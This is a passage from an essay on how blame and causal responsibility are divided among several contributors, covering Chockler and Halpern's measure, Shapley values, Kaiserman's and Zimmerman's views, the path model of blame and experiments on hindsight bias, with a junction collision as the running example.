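The later figure is closer to what a court needs. Chockler and Halpern borrow a case from the statistician Glenn Shafer in which Joe sprays his cornfield with insecticide, raising a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. The neighbour catches one, at a cost of $300. Of every thirty colds caught after such spraying, ten would not have happened without it, so Joe's degree of blame is 1/3 and the damage attributable to him is $100.

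### Agents who act in turn

These definitions are harder to apply when agents respond to each other. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies models in which several agents make a series of decisions, each with limited information. In one example, an assassin poisons a victim's water and would have tried again later if the first attempt had not gone ahead. The first poisoning is decisive only if one also supposes that the assassin would not have tried again. That supposition counts as a change, so the assassin's degree of responsibility falls from 1 to 1/2. An assassin with no second plan would have kept a degree of 1, so the measure assigns less responsibility to the more determined assassin. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that changes to an agent's own other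 decisions should no longer lower that agent's degree.

They also describe a bodyguard who puts an antidote in the victim's water while the assassin watches. The assassin then poisons the wine. The degree of responsibility relies on Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause, which counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death because an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin chose the wine only because the antidote was in the water. Triantafyllou and colleagues' own definition does not count the bodyguard's choice as a cause. In simulations of the card game Goofspiel, correcting for such problems changed the players' degrees of responsibility by as much as 50% to 112% in total, depending on the method.

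Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, consider two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction. The first car would have a 20% chance of failing to stop if it braked, and the second a 60% chance. Neither brakes, and they crash. Mu and Najib combine a version of the NESS test with the Shapley value and get shares of 0.64 for the first car and 0.24 for the second. The shares total 0.88 because there was a 12% chance of a crash even if both cars had braked. Both cars made the same choice, but the first gets a larger share because its braking was more likely to prevent the crash. This is a reasonable measure of effect, but using it to measure blame means that fitting a car with better brakes increases its share whenever it fails to use them.

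A stricter test is whether an agent could have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, apply it to two factories that each hold enough pollutant to do the damage. If they decide at the same time, neither can guarantee a clean result, so nobody is responsible even when only one of them pollutes. If the second factory decides after seeing that the first has held back, it can guarantee a clean result and is responsible if it pollutes. But if the first factory pollutes, there is still nobody responsible for the damage. Jiang and Naumov therefore hold an agent responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible, if the agent could have prevented that. The first factory is responsible in this sense because it could have held back.

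*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) applies the same idea to a real crash. The uncle of one of its authors braked for a yellow light, and a lorry too heavy to stop in time hit his car from behind and broke his neck. The uncle could have prevented the crash by driving on, but once he braked, the lorry driver could not. Under the definition, the uncle is therefore responsible for his own injury and the lorry driver is not, although few people would blame a driver for stopping at a traffic light.

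Bad actors can also exploit a rule based only on effects. In Du and Chen's system, every message between agents carries a signature, and the auditor replays an incident with one command changed to see whether the harm would still have occurred. An insider could program one agent to do damage whenever it receives a message from a second, innocent agent, and to behave well otherwise. The innocent agent's message would then be a genuine but-for cause, with a degree of 1. Du and Chen guard against this by finding an agent culpable only if it also broke a rule that applied to it, which the innocent agent did not.

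### "Someone else would have done it"

Suppose the courier says that if he had refused the delivery, the company would have sent a colleague who would have sped into the same cyclist. Under the but-for test, this excuse succeeds completely, because the collision would have happened anyway. It fails under the NESS test, because the colleague never made the delivery and so cannot belong to any set of actual conditions. In a simple model, Chockler and Halpern's measure reduces the courier's degree of responsibility to 1/2 with one colleague standing by and to 1/3 with two.

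Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, tested whether people give such a discount. Participants read about a village where building a ship takes one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. In every scene three people had built a ship, and participants rated how responsible each of them was on a scale from 0 to 100. What varied was who else could have stepped in. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances that each potential replacement would have been available, then

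replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Three replacements who are each 25% likely to be available make a person 58% replaceable, and three who are each 75% likely make it 98%.

Ratings fell as craftspeople became easier to replace, and the first replacement lowered them more than later ones did. In the second experiment, a craftsperson with four busy replacements got an average rating of 69.5, against 63.3 for one whose four replacements were mostly free. Counting replacements alone would predict no difference, since both craftspeople had four. These effects are modest. In the first experiment, the replacement model was the better fit for 32 of the 50 participants who judged craftspeople. The other 18 were better fitted by a simpler model in which all three builders are equally responsible because the ship needed all of them.

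These results are only indirect evidence about the courier's excuse. Every ship was a success, so the experiments tested how people assign credit. Wu and Gerstenberg predict the same pattern for blame, and cite an experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech in which more people were willing to have a mouse killed for money when they traded in a market than when they decided alone. That is evidence that people excuse themselves in this way, but not that others accept the excuse. Wu and Gerstenberg also found much the same pattern when participants rated gears in a machine, which people don't blame. The ratings may therefore reflect how important a part was more than how much criticism it deserved.

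There are good reasons to reject the excuse when assigning blame. A rare skill makes a contribution more valuable, which may justify giving more credit to someone who is hard to replace. But other people's willingness to speed doesn't make speeding less dangerous or the courier less free to refuse. The discount also has perverse results when the others do act. If a second van had also blocked the view, the first van owner's degree would fall from 1/2 to 1/3. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs quote the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's objection that a wrongdoer could then escape blame by inviting a few more friends to take part. They suggest instead that large groups seem less blameworthy because it is harder to be the exception when everyone around you does the same thing.

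Their alternative is to measure how close an act came to being sufficient for the outcome, which doesn't change when others independently do the same thing. This measure also distinguishes the company that dumped nine units from the one that dumped one. It is less helpful in the junction case. Speeding was sufficient only if something also hid the cyclist, and the van and the missing lights were each sufficient only if someone was also speeding. If closeness means the number of other faults required, all three are equally close because each required one.

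The discount makes more sense in engineering. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure, and they recommend it for checking that a system can survive the failure of a part. A part with a degree of 1 has no backup, and adding backups should lower the number. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes an IBM tool that uses the related definition of a cause to mark where a hardware design went wrong, without blaming anyone. The courier's excuse similarly helps identify what to fix. If a colleague would have driven just as fast, dismissing the courier will not prevent the next collision, and the company needs to change its schedule.

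## Judging each contributor separately

Percentages and degrees of responsibility both allow one person's blame to fall because somebody else also did wrong. Michael Zimmerman rejected this in 1985, arguing that nobody's responsibility shrinks merely because others are responsible too. Talk of "sharing" responsibility suggests otherwise, because it implies a fixed amount, like a pie, with smaller slices for each person when there are more wrongdoers.

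Kaiserman calls the belief in a fixed amount of responsibility the "pie fallacy", and thinks it is common among philosophers and non-philosophers alike. Some therapists ask patients who feel guilty about an event to draw a pie chart of everyone responsible for it, so that the patient's own slice looks smaller. Kaiserman accepts that the exercise may help, but doubts that it rests on a true picture of responsibility.

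His own view is that a person's responsibility for an outcome depends entirely on facts about that person, the outcome and the relations between them. The relations that count are how much the person's act contributed to the outcome, how freely the person acted, and how far the person could have foreseen the result. Other people can influence all three. If someone slips a man a drug that makes him uncontrollably violent, the man is not responsible for the injuries he causes, because he lacks control. An illness with the same effect would excuse him equally.

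### Three shootings

Kaiserman tests this view on three shootings, adapted from a pair of cases in Bernstein's *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*. In the first, one assassin shoots a man dead. In the second, two assassins who know nothing of each other shoot him at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. In the third, two assassins again shoot at the same moment, but unknown to them, the victim is so hardy that it takes both bullets to kill him.

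| Case | Zimmerman | Kaiserman | Chockler and Halpern's degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assassin | Fully responsible | Fully responsible | 1 |
| Two assassins, either bullet enough | Each fully responsible | Each fully responsible | 1/2 each |
| Two assassins, both bullets needed | Each fully responsible | Each partly responsible | 1 each |

Zimmerman and Kaiserman agree that in the second shooting, a case of overdetermination, each assassin is no less responsible than a lone killer would be. Each bullet was enough to kill, whether or not the other was fired. There is therefore no fixed amount of responsibility for the death, because if there were, each assassin would have to bear less of it than a lone killer.

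Zimmerman and Kaiserman disagree about the hardy victim, a case of joint causation in which two assassins shoot someone whom neither bullet would have killed alone. Zimmerman points out that every cause needs help from other conditions. A bullet kills only if nothing is in its way and the victim isn't wearing a bulletproof vest. In the hardy victim's case, one of the necessary conditions is another person's shot, and Zimmerman sees no reason why that should matter. Kaiserman replies that when people judge responsibility, they hold normal facts fixed, such as the absence of a vest, and count only the remaining facts as causes. A second assassin's shot is not part of the normal background, so he counts both shots as causes and holds each assassin only partly responsible for the killing.

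This argument does not depend on the other assassin's guilt, so it does not treat responsibility as a pie to be divided. Suppose the second assassin reasonably believed his gun held blanks, or suppose there was no second assassin and a gun on a shelf went off by accident. The first assassin's contribution and responsibility would be the same. But a rule that divides a fixed total among the guilty would make him bear all of it.

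Chockler and Halpern's measure reverses Kaiserman's verdicts on the two double shootings, and Kaiserman suspects that the pie fallacy is the reason. Chockler and Halpern explain the lower degrees in a one-sided vote by saying that responsibility is more diffuse. But they admit that it also seems more diffuse in a 100–99 vote than in a 1–0 vote, although their measure gives every voter on the winning side a 1 in both cases. The impression seems to come from the larger number of people. This is a good objection to using the intuition to support the measure, but a weaker objection to the measure itself, which still correctly describes how close each act came to being decisive.

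### Responsibility that seems to pass to someone else

Treating responsibility as a fixed amount also encourages the idea that one wrongdoer can take over another's responsibility. In another of Kaiserman's examples, a man plants a bomb outside his victim's house and lights the fuse, which fizzles out. Another enemy of the victim happens to walk past and relights it, and the victim dies. The bomber seems less responsible for the death than he would have been if his own fuse had burned down. But his responsibility seems reduced just as much if lightning relights the fuse, and lightning can't take on any responsibility. Kaiserman argues that the bomber is less responsible in both versions because his lighting the fuse wasn't enough to kill the victim.

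Pressure from another person works similarly. Suppose a villain sends a trolley towards ten people, knowing that a bystander will divert it onto a track where it will kill only one, the villain's real target. Some philosophers say that responsibility for the death shifts from the bystander to the villain. Kaiserman disagrees, because the bystander has the same reasons and the same control as if the trolley had run away by accident. The bystander is responsible for the one death in both cases, and may still deserve praise for saving ten people. This would change if the villain had hypnotised the bystander, because the bystander would then not have been acting for reasons at all.

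By the same reasoning, the courier is no less responsible merely because his employer, who set an impossible schedule, is also responsible. To reduce his responsibility, he would need to show that the pressure impaired his control, for instance because fear of dismissal left him unable to weigh the danger.

### The van owner and the missing lights

The junction case shows how much this dispute matters. If the cyclist had been riding with lights and everything else had been the same, the collision would have required both the speeding and the van. The van owner would then have had a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/2.

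| Assessment of the van owner | Cyclist has lights | Cyclist has no lights |
|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern's degree | 1 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Kaiserman's reasoning | Partly responsible | Responsible to the same extent |
| Zimmerman's reasoning | Fully responsible | Fully responsible |

In both versions, the van owner parked in the same place and knew the same things, and the van and the speeding were enough to cause the collision. On Kaiserman's reasoning, the missing lights added a second sufficient combination without weakening the first, so they don't reduce the van owner's responsibility. If payments followed the Shapley value, however, the cyclist's carelessness would save the van owner about $33,000 of a $100,000 loss.

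A lower payment may still be fair. Kaiserman separates responsibility from liability, and notes the common assumption that compensation must add up to what the victim lost. On that assumption, what one party owes depends on how responsible the others are, even though that party's own responsibility does not. Kaiserman disputes the assumption, but a reader can accept his view of responsibility without agreeing with him about payment. A court could reduce what the van owner owes because the cyclist should bear part of the loss, without blaming the van owner any less.

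An AI system that gives percentages should therefore state what they divide. It may be right to say that the van owner should pay 17% of the loss, even when it is wrong to say that the owner is only 17% to blame.

### Contributions too small to notice

Some harms have so many contributors that none of them seems to have done any harm. In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred villagers sitting down to lunch, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each eats one villager's lunch. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. The villagers go as hungry as before, but no bandit has taken enough from any one villager for that villager to miss it.

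Derek Parfit's 1984 example of the harmless torturers does the same with pain. Each of a thousand torturers used to turn a switch a thousand times on a machine attached to one victim. Now each presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

Glover divided the harm among the contributors. If it takes a hundred acts to make a noticeable difference, each act does a hundredth of the harm. A bandit who takes a hundredth of each of a hundred lunches has taken the equivalent of one lunch, the same as the week before. This seems right, but it depends on there being as many victims as bandits. A short essay from Indiana University's philosophy department describes a million people who each drop a grain of sand into a pit to kill one man. Division makes each of them responsible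 for only a millionth of a death, so nobody is held responsible for murder.

Parfit used a case about rescuers to reject dividing a group's total effect among its members. He also held that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. On this view, if many torturers each add imperceptibly to their victims' pain, each torturer acts wrongly even if none of them individually makes a difference.

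Shelly Kagan argued in 2011 that when many people cause harm together, some of them must individually make a difference. Suppose a shop orders another 25 chickens each time it sells 25. Most purchases change nothing, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 birds, so the expected effect of buying a chicken is that the shop orders one more. Kagan thought much the same was true of torturers who each press a button that increases a victim's pain by an amount that seems too small to notice. A victim who reports no pain at the start and agony at the end must change the report somewhere in between, so at least one press must make a difference that the victim notices.

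Julia Nefsky replied in the same year that this overlooks vagueness. A person can go from a full head of hair to bald without the loss of any single hair making the difference, and a series of presses may take a victim from comfort to agony in a similar way. She also pointed out that where there is a trigger, the expected harm need not equal the average, because a contributor may have good reason to think that the total is nowhere near a threshold.

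If Kagan's argument succeeds, it gives each torturer a strong reason not to press the button. It helps less with the pit, where each grain might have a one in a million chance of being the fatal one, so its expected effect is again a millionth of a death. Anyone who thinks each participant is guilty of the whole murder needs a reason that doesn't depend on the size of the effect.

### Taking part in a common plan

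Christopher Kutz found such a reason in what the participants intend. *Interconnected Blameworthiness* (Collins and de Haan, 2021) quotes his "Complicity Principle" from 2000. Under this principle, a person who intentionally participates in the wrong others do or the harm they cause is accountable for what those others do. Each participant is also accountable for what they all do together, "independently of the actual difference I make". People who drop sand into a pit to kill the man inside share the aim of killing him, so each must answer for his death.

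Ludwig (2019), in *From Individual to Collective Responsibility*, also argues that people who intend a death don't become less responsible for it by acting together. In his example, ten men beat another man to death with equal numbers of equally powerful blows, all of which are necessary to kill him. If responsibility were proportional to causal contribution, each would be responsible for a tenth of a death, and they could reduce that share by inviting more people to join in. Ludwig finds this unacceptable because each man intended the whole death and helped cause it.

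Ludwig doubts that each of them is responsible for the whole death only because a death can't be divided. If ten thieves together steal $100 million from a mint, the money divides easily, but he sees the same objection to holding each thief responsible for only a tenth of the theft. The essay from Indiana University gives a different explanation. Someone who acts as part of a plan relies on the other participants, much as a gunman relies on the mechanism of his gun or a person who pushes someone off a cliff relies on gravity, and relying on people is no better an excuse.

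Overdetermination doesn't excuse contributors either. In the essay's main example, taken from a Shirley Jackson story, about 300 villagers stone a neighbour to death. If half of them would have been enough, each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. But if that were an excuse, a murderer could escape blame by recruiting more helpers.

Neither argument applies as easily to the junction case, because the courier, the van owner and the cyclist had no common project and none of them was counting on anyone else's carelessness. Kutz's principle doesn't cover strangers in an online pile-on either. Ludwig tries to extend full responsibility to harms that a group foresees but doesn't intend, including climate change. He starts from the premise that cases with no relevant difference deserve the same verdict, but many people will think the shared intention to kill was the relevant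 difference.

### Whether full blame is too much

The obvious problem with blaming every contributor fully is that the villager who throws one pebble then seems as guilty of murder as the neighbour who throws the heaviest rock, and a person who drives to work seems to answer for all of global warming. The essay from Indiana University accepts that such a burden seems "too huge to bear". In Paroline v. United States, the Supreme Court declined to impose a similar burden. Joint and several liability can make one contributor answer for the whole harm, but it determines only who pays.

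Kaiserman removes part of the problem by distinguishing responsibility from its consequences. How much punishment or blame a person deserves also depends on their duties and reasons, so two people who are equally responsible for a death may deserve very different treatment.

Collins and de Haan also use Zimmerman's distinction between the scope of blame and its degree. Scope is what a person is to blame for, and degree is how much. If somebody breaks a promise, the scope is the broken promise, and the degree depends on things like whether the person intended to break it or could have foreseen doing so. A gang's leader and a frightened lookout can therefore both be to blame for the same killing, with the lookout much less to blame.

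This reply works only if the degree of blame reflects knowledge, intention and control rather than the size of the contribution. If the pebble thrower were only slightly to blame because a pebble does little damage, the million people around the pit would again be almost innocent. Judging by knowledge, intention and control also means that an eager murderer is no less to blame for contributing only a single grain of sand, which seems right.

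Collins and de Haan also think that Kutz often makes the scope of accountability too wide. They describe three siblings who set out to protect their youngest sibling from a bully. Two tell him off, but the eldest beats him up, which the others didn't expect and wouldn't have approved of. Kutz's principle makes all three accountable for the beating, because it was a foreseeable way of pursuing their common aim. In another case, about looters, Kutz gives the same scope to the person who ran down the street first, urging everyone to start, and to a shy latecomer who takes goods from shops that others have broken into.

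They propose that the scope of each member's blame should grow with three features of the group: how much its members share intentions, influence one another, and know about each other's plans. When all three are at their maximum, each member is to blame for the entire harm. When they are weaker, each is to blame for a part that overlaps with the others' parts. When they are absent, each is to blame only for a separate part.

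The van owner and the cyclist had no connection with each other or with the courier, so they belong at the bottom of this scale. The courier and the employer rank higher because the schedule influenced the driving and the employer presumably knew it would. This ranking of the relationships is sensible, but it leaves the van owner to blame for a separate "portion" of the collision, and somebody has to work out how large that portion is.

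### Whether causes come in shares

Bernstein doubts that any leading theory of causation can supply such portions. She starts from the attractive principle that agents are responsible for an outcome in proportion to how much they causally contributed to it. She then asks which assassins contributed more, those whose bullets were each enough to kill the victim or those whose bullets were enough only together.

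Either answer can be defended. If causing an outcome means transferring energy, two bullets that were both needed each did less, because each supplied only part of the energy. But if it means that the outcome depends on the cause, each bullet did more, because the hardy victim would have survived without it. Bernstein illustrates the second idea with five soldiers who must all press their buttons to launch a weapon at a group of children, so any one of them can save the children by refusing. She finds no principled rule for choosing between the two ideas and concludes that the ordinary notion of a cause leaves the question open.

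Bernstein's example of a hundred assassins is awkward for Zimmerman and Kaiserman. Each assassin presses a button that would be enough to launch a fatal missile. Bernstein reports that many people feel the number of assassins lessens the responsibility of each. Kaiserman can attribute that feeling to the pie fallacy, but his argument that it is a fallacy relies on a feeling about two assassins.

None of the theories Bernstein examines measures contribution in a way that fits moral judgment:

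- **Energy transfer.** A soldier who dances on her launch button puts more energy into it than a colleague who presses his, but she is no more responsible for the launch.
- **The but-for test.** An outcome either depends on an act or does not, so the test can't rank two necessary acts.
- **Influence.** The philosopher David Lewis measured causation by how far small changes to an act would change the outcome. A scientist who mounts a weapon on a launch pad for testing influences the details of its flight more than the politician who later breaks into the controls and fires it, but the politician is more responsible.
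- **Causal models.** These can produce the expected ranking if the modeller builds in norms and intentions. The moral judgment then goes into the model instead of coming out of it.

Omissions are even harder to judge. Suppose Joe needs $800 for rent. Two friends owe him $500 each and two owe him $300 each, but none pays, and he loses his home. The friends who owed more seem more responsible, although no energy passed from any friend to Joe and no single repayment would have covered the rent. In the junction example, riding without lights is also an omission.

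Carolina Sartorio goes further in Justice Everywhere's *Causation Doesn’t Come in Degrees*, arguing that if causal contributions had sizes, there would be several equally plausible but conflicting ways to measure them. She takes this conflict as a reason to think the sizes are an illusion. Some theorists of war argue that civilians are not liable to attack because they contribute so little to an unjust war. If Sartorio is right, these theorists would need a different argument.

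Kaiserman does offer a measure, based on how close each cause came to being enough by itself. Suppose that a drunk driver crashes in a rainstorm, and that the chance of a crash was 0.9 given the drunkenness and 0.2 given the storm. Kaiserman's *Partial Liability—Corrigendum* (2017) gives the drunkenness a contribution of

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.82

and the storm the remaining 0.18. Unlike a jury, Kaiserman is willing to give a share to the weather. But the contributions to a joint cause always add up to 1, so they behave much like slices of a pie. If the crash had also required a worn tyre, with a chance of 0.9 given the tyre and the other chances unchanged, the driver's contribution would fall to 0.45, although the driver had drunk no less.

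Zimmerman avoids this result by denying that causal contribution has degrees. But then he has no causal reason to hold the company that dumped nine units of chemicals into the river more responsible than the company that dumped one.

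## Putting fault before causal contribution

Even if causal contributions have no sizes, the company that dumped nine units of chemicals may be more to blame than the one that dumped one. It may have known that the fish were at risk, while the other company reasonably thought its single unit harmless. The view that puts fault first assigns blame mostly by what each contributor intended and knew, what they owed to others and what they could have prevented. On this view, people must have played a part in an outcome to be to blame for it, but playing a bigger part does not in itself make them more to blame.

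*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a story that shows the appeal of this view. During an artillery exercise, a general orders a strike on either of two abandoned buildings and lets a platoon leader choose which. The platoon leader chooses building A, and a soldier carries out the strike, injuring workers who are cleaning the building. The injuries depended on what all three people did, so the but-for test can't separate them. But their faults differ. The general didn't know about the workers, though perhaps someone should have checked. The soldier knew but was under orders. The platoon leader knew and could have chosen the other building.

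### The path model

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, describe how people weigh these considerations. Under their "path model", an observer works through a series of questions:

1. Has something happened that violates a norm?
2. Did a person or group cause it? If not, the observer may be angry or sad but has nobody to blame.
3. Did the agent bring it about intentionally?
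4. If so, what were the agent's reasons? Self-defence reduces the blame, and a selfish or vengeful motive increases it.
5. If not, did the agent have an obligation to prevent it, and the capacity to do so? Capacity includes being able to foresee the event as well as having the means to stop it.

The observer asks either the fourth question or the fifth, depending on the answer to the third. The second usually has a yes-or-no answer, and even a modest causal role is enough for the observer to go on to ask about intention. People can skip questions whose answers are obvious, such as whether a school shooting was an accident.

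Malle and colleagues tested the order of the questions by giving people brief descriptions of bad events and letting them ask whatever else they wanted. People mostly asked first about causes, then about intention and then, for intentional acts, about reasons. The pattern was less clear for accidents, where they often asked about prevention but also about background details and other people's involvement. In another experiment, participants read sentences such as "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most people take to describe an accident. They were slower to revise their blame after learning Eric's reasons than after learning whether he could have prevented the injury. The model predicts this because an observer who learns that Eric had a reason must go back and change the answer about intention.

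These experiments are about how people assign blame, and it takes a further argument to show that they should assign it this way. Malle and colleagues suggest that blame exists to regulate behaviour and does so best when it concentrates on what people can control. Someone who thinks blame must be deserved, regardless of the good it does, would need a different argument, but could reach much the same criteria by holding that people deserve blame only for what they control.

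Earlier theories by the psychologists Kelly Shaver and Bernard Weiner put a judgment of responsibility between causation and blame. In Yu and colleagues' summary, the observer first decides how far the agent is accountable, allowing for things like coercion and ignorance, and then whether a justification or excuse removes the blame. Malle and colleagues leave out the middle stage because researchers have used "responsibility" to mean causation, intention, duty and even blame. Their model still distinguishes a justified killing from a murder, but on the basis of the agent's reasons.

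Malle and colleagues' disagreement with Weiner matters more in practice. For Weiner, blame depends on whether the cause of the outcome was controllable, so a student who fails an exam because they didn't study is to blame. Malle and colleagues object that people can control an act without being able to foresee its effects. At a party, Jesse mentions how healthy his 80-year-old father is, which upsets Gina, whose own father has just died at the same age. Jesse could control what he said but had no way of knowing it would hurt her. Malle and colleagues therefore ask whether the agent could have prevented the outcome.

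### Two van owners

Suppose a neighbour had warned the van owner that vehicles parked in that spot at the junction hid cyclists from drivers, and the owner parked there anyway. Now suppose instead that the van had broken down there a minute earlier and the owner could not move it. The van blocks the view equally in both cases.

| Question | Warned owner | Owner whose van broke down |
|---|---|---|
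| Does the van pass the NESS test? | Yes | Yes |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Did the owner intend the collision? | No | No |
| Did the owner have an obligation? | Yes, not to park there | Only to alert traffic, if there was time |
| Could the owner have foreseen the danger and avoided it? | Yes | Barely |
| Blame | Considerable | Little or none |

An owner who had parked there to cause a crash would be on the path for intentional acts and would deserve more blame than either.

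The Shapley value also stays at 1/6 in both versions if the van remains on the list of contributors. But Ferey and Dehez's list includes only wrongful acts, so a judge who found the van's owner not at fault might remove the van and treat it as part of the scene. The missing lights would then make no difference, because the van would hide the cyclist anyway, and the courier's share would rise from two thirds to the whole loss.

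The junction case also raises a difficulty for the path model. Neither the van owner nor the cyclist could have prevented the collision alone, so the question about capacity, taken literally, brings back the but-for test and excuses them both. A defender of the model can reply that the question should be about the danger as the owner could have understood it. Most cyclists use lights, so the owner had good reason to think that parking elsewhere would protect cyclists. That seems the better reading, but it makes the owner's blame depend more on the risk taken than on the collision.

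Blaming the cyclist calls for care because the cyclist is also the victim. Malle and colleagues cite research in which people who focused on what a rape victim could have done differently thought the assault more preventable and blamed the victim more. Niemi and Young (2014) suggest in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape* that their research may have found exceptions to standard models of blame. As a guide to how people ought to blame, however, the path model requires both an obligation and a capacity to prevent the harm, and nobody has an obligation to prevent their own rape. Cyclists do have an obligation to use lights at night, so it is fair to ask why this one had none.

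### Blame in groups

People seem to care about more than fault when they judge a group. In *Spreading the blame*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) had 69 people each play a game with three computer players, where everyone on the team estimated the number of triangles in a diagram. Each participant played under one of three rules: the team lost if its members' errors added up to more than 6, if its worst player was wrong by more than 2, or if nobody got the exact answer. After each of ten rounds, participants rated every player's responsibility for the result from 0 to 10. The ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total.

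Suppose the worst-player rule applied and the errors were 4, 1, 2 and 3. The first and last players each did enough to lose the round, so the loss was overdetermined. Three theories predict different ratings:

| Theory | Error of 4 | Error of 1 | Error of 2 | Error of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility matches the size of the error | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| But-for test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chockler and Halpern's degree, times 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

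Across all rounds, Chockler and Halpern's measure had a median correlation of 0.61 with participants' ratings, compared with 0.46 for the but-for test and 0.42 for the size of the error. It fit best for 52 of the 69 participants, and the size of the error fit best for the other 17. If causation were only an entry condition, it is hard to see why a player's rating should depend on whether a teammate had also failed. But participants were rating responsibility for wins as well as losses, and had no reason to think any player was careless or malicious. The experiment therefore shows how people use causal information when players differ little in fault, but not how much they would use it when fault differs more.

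The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun reported in 2011 that when people judged each contributor's responsibility as a percentage, the percentages totaled about 100% for two contributors but more than 100% for three or more. People may divide responsibility between two contributors but judge the members of a larger group more independently, as Zimmerman recommends. Requiring the percentages to total 100% would hide this difference.

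Judgments of fault also depend on who is judging. Psychologists have long found that people tend to explain others' behaviour by character and to underestimate circumstances. Votruba asked the participants in her study of Rick's collision with the bus how far they agreed with six statements, such as that personality mostly determines how people behave. Participants assigned Rick a larger percentage if they put more weight on personality, and a smaller one if they put more weight on situations. Together, these tendencies explained only about 6% of the variation, so they don't seem to be a serious problem for a view that relies on judgments of fault.

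### When fault affects judgments of cause

People's judgments of fault can influence what they regard as a cause, although the path model puts causation before fault. In an experiment by the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk that administrative assistants may take but professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take one, and later she has none left to write down an important message. Participants agreed much more strongly that the professor had caused the problem than that the assistant had.

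When one person breaks a rule, it can also change how much people see others as causes. *Causal superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) reports four experiments on this effect. At the junction, for example, the van could seem less of a cause because the courier was speeding. The researchers suggest that people consider what would have happened if the rule-breaker had behaved properly. *Immoral Professors and Malfunctioning Tools* defends a similar explanation with evidence that people also see a tool as more of a cause when it malfunctions, even though they don't consider the tool immoral.

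The psychologist Mark Alicke's explanation is less flattering. He thinks people want to blame those they dislike and exaggerate the evidence to justify it. His 1992 experiment described a driver who had a collision while speeding home to hide something from his parents. Participants considered him more of a cause of the collision if he was hiding cocaine than if he was hiding an anniversary present for his parents. Malle and colleagues reply that people may have assumed the man with the cocaine drove faster or paid less attention. The philosopher Justin Sytsma later repeated the experiment and found that people did think the two drivers differed in ability.

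Malle and colleagues also point to four studies in which people revised their blame after learning something new. People raised their ratings about as readily as they lowered them, whereas people looking for reasons to blame should have been readier to raise them. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* adds that communities expect people to support their blame with evidence, which discourages blaming on a whim.

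These replies are less effective against the experiments in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* (Güver and Kneer, 2025), which tested rules with no bearing on the harm, such as one that lets people rollerblade on a footpath unless they are wearing a grey shirt. In five experiments with 2,688 participants, breaking an irrelevant or pointless rule still made a person seem more of a cause. Differences in what the rule-breakers seemed to know, want or be able to foresee did not explain the effect. Imagining that they had obeyed the rule doesn't explain it either, because a rollerblader in a blue shirt would have hit the same pedestrian.

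This is a particular problem for anyone who weighs fault and causal strength separately, as American juries do when they set percentages. If the courier's speeding has already made him seem more of a cause, his fault counts twice. The same effect makes some evidence against the fault-first view harder to interpret. *Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm* (2010) found that ratings of causal impact predicted blame, while ratings of control and foreseeability did not. But the causal ratings may themselves have reflected negligence, so the finding may not count against the view. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, argues that judgments of blame and cause can influence each other.

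### Outcomes and hindsight

A view that puts fault first should treat two equally careless people alike even if only one does any harm. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń found that people often don't. In their first experiment, 169 participants read about a strawberry farmer who houses her workers near a river that flooded two years earlier. She has paid for flood protection in the past, but this year she expects no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. Some participants read that the river stayed low, while others read that an unforeseen downpour flooded the houses and killed a worker and two children. The second group thought a flood had been more likely all along, and considered the farmer more negligent and more to blame.

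Malle and colleagues had argued before this experiment that such effects are small and often reasonable. They cite a review of earlier studies that found an average correlation of only 0.17 between the severity of an outcome and blame. A worse outcome can also be evidence of worse conduct, since a driver who kills a pedestrian was probably paying less attention than one who bumps into somebody. In one of Alicke's experiments, a homeowner shoots a man he takes for a burglar, and people blame him more if the man turns out to be his daughter's boyfriend. But in that version the homeowner has also made a mistake, and people may reasonably wonder whether he should have checked.

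This defence works better for the homeowner than for the farmer. Participants knew what the farmer had decided and why, and both groups had the same information about her conduct. Kneer and Skoczeń also found that the outcome had a much weaker effect when the same people judged both endings, which suggests that people don't endorse this effect on reflection. Professional training may not remove it. *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports an experiment in which knowing the outcome influenced judges' findings of negligence in a criminal case.

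The outcome affected blame mainly by changing what people thought the farmer had reason to believe and whether they thought she was negligent. Putting fault first therefore does not protect against hindsight, because hindsight distorts the judgments of foresight that the view relies on. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility ignores what anyone could foresee, so it avoids this problem, but their measure of blame does not avoid it.

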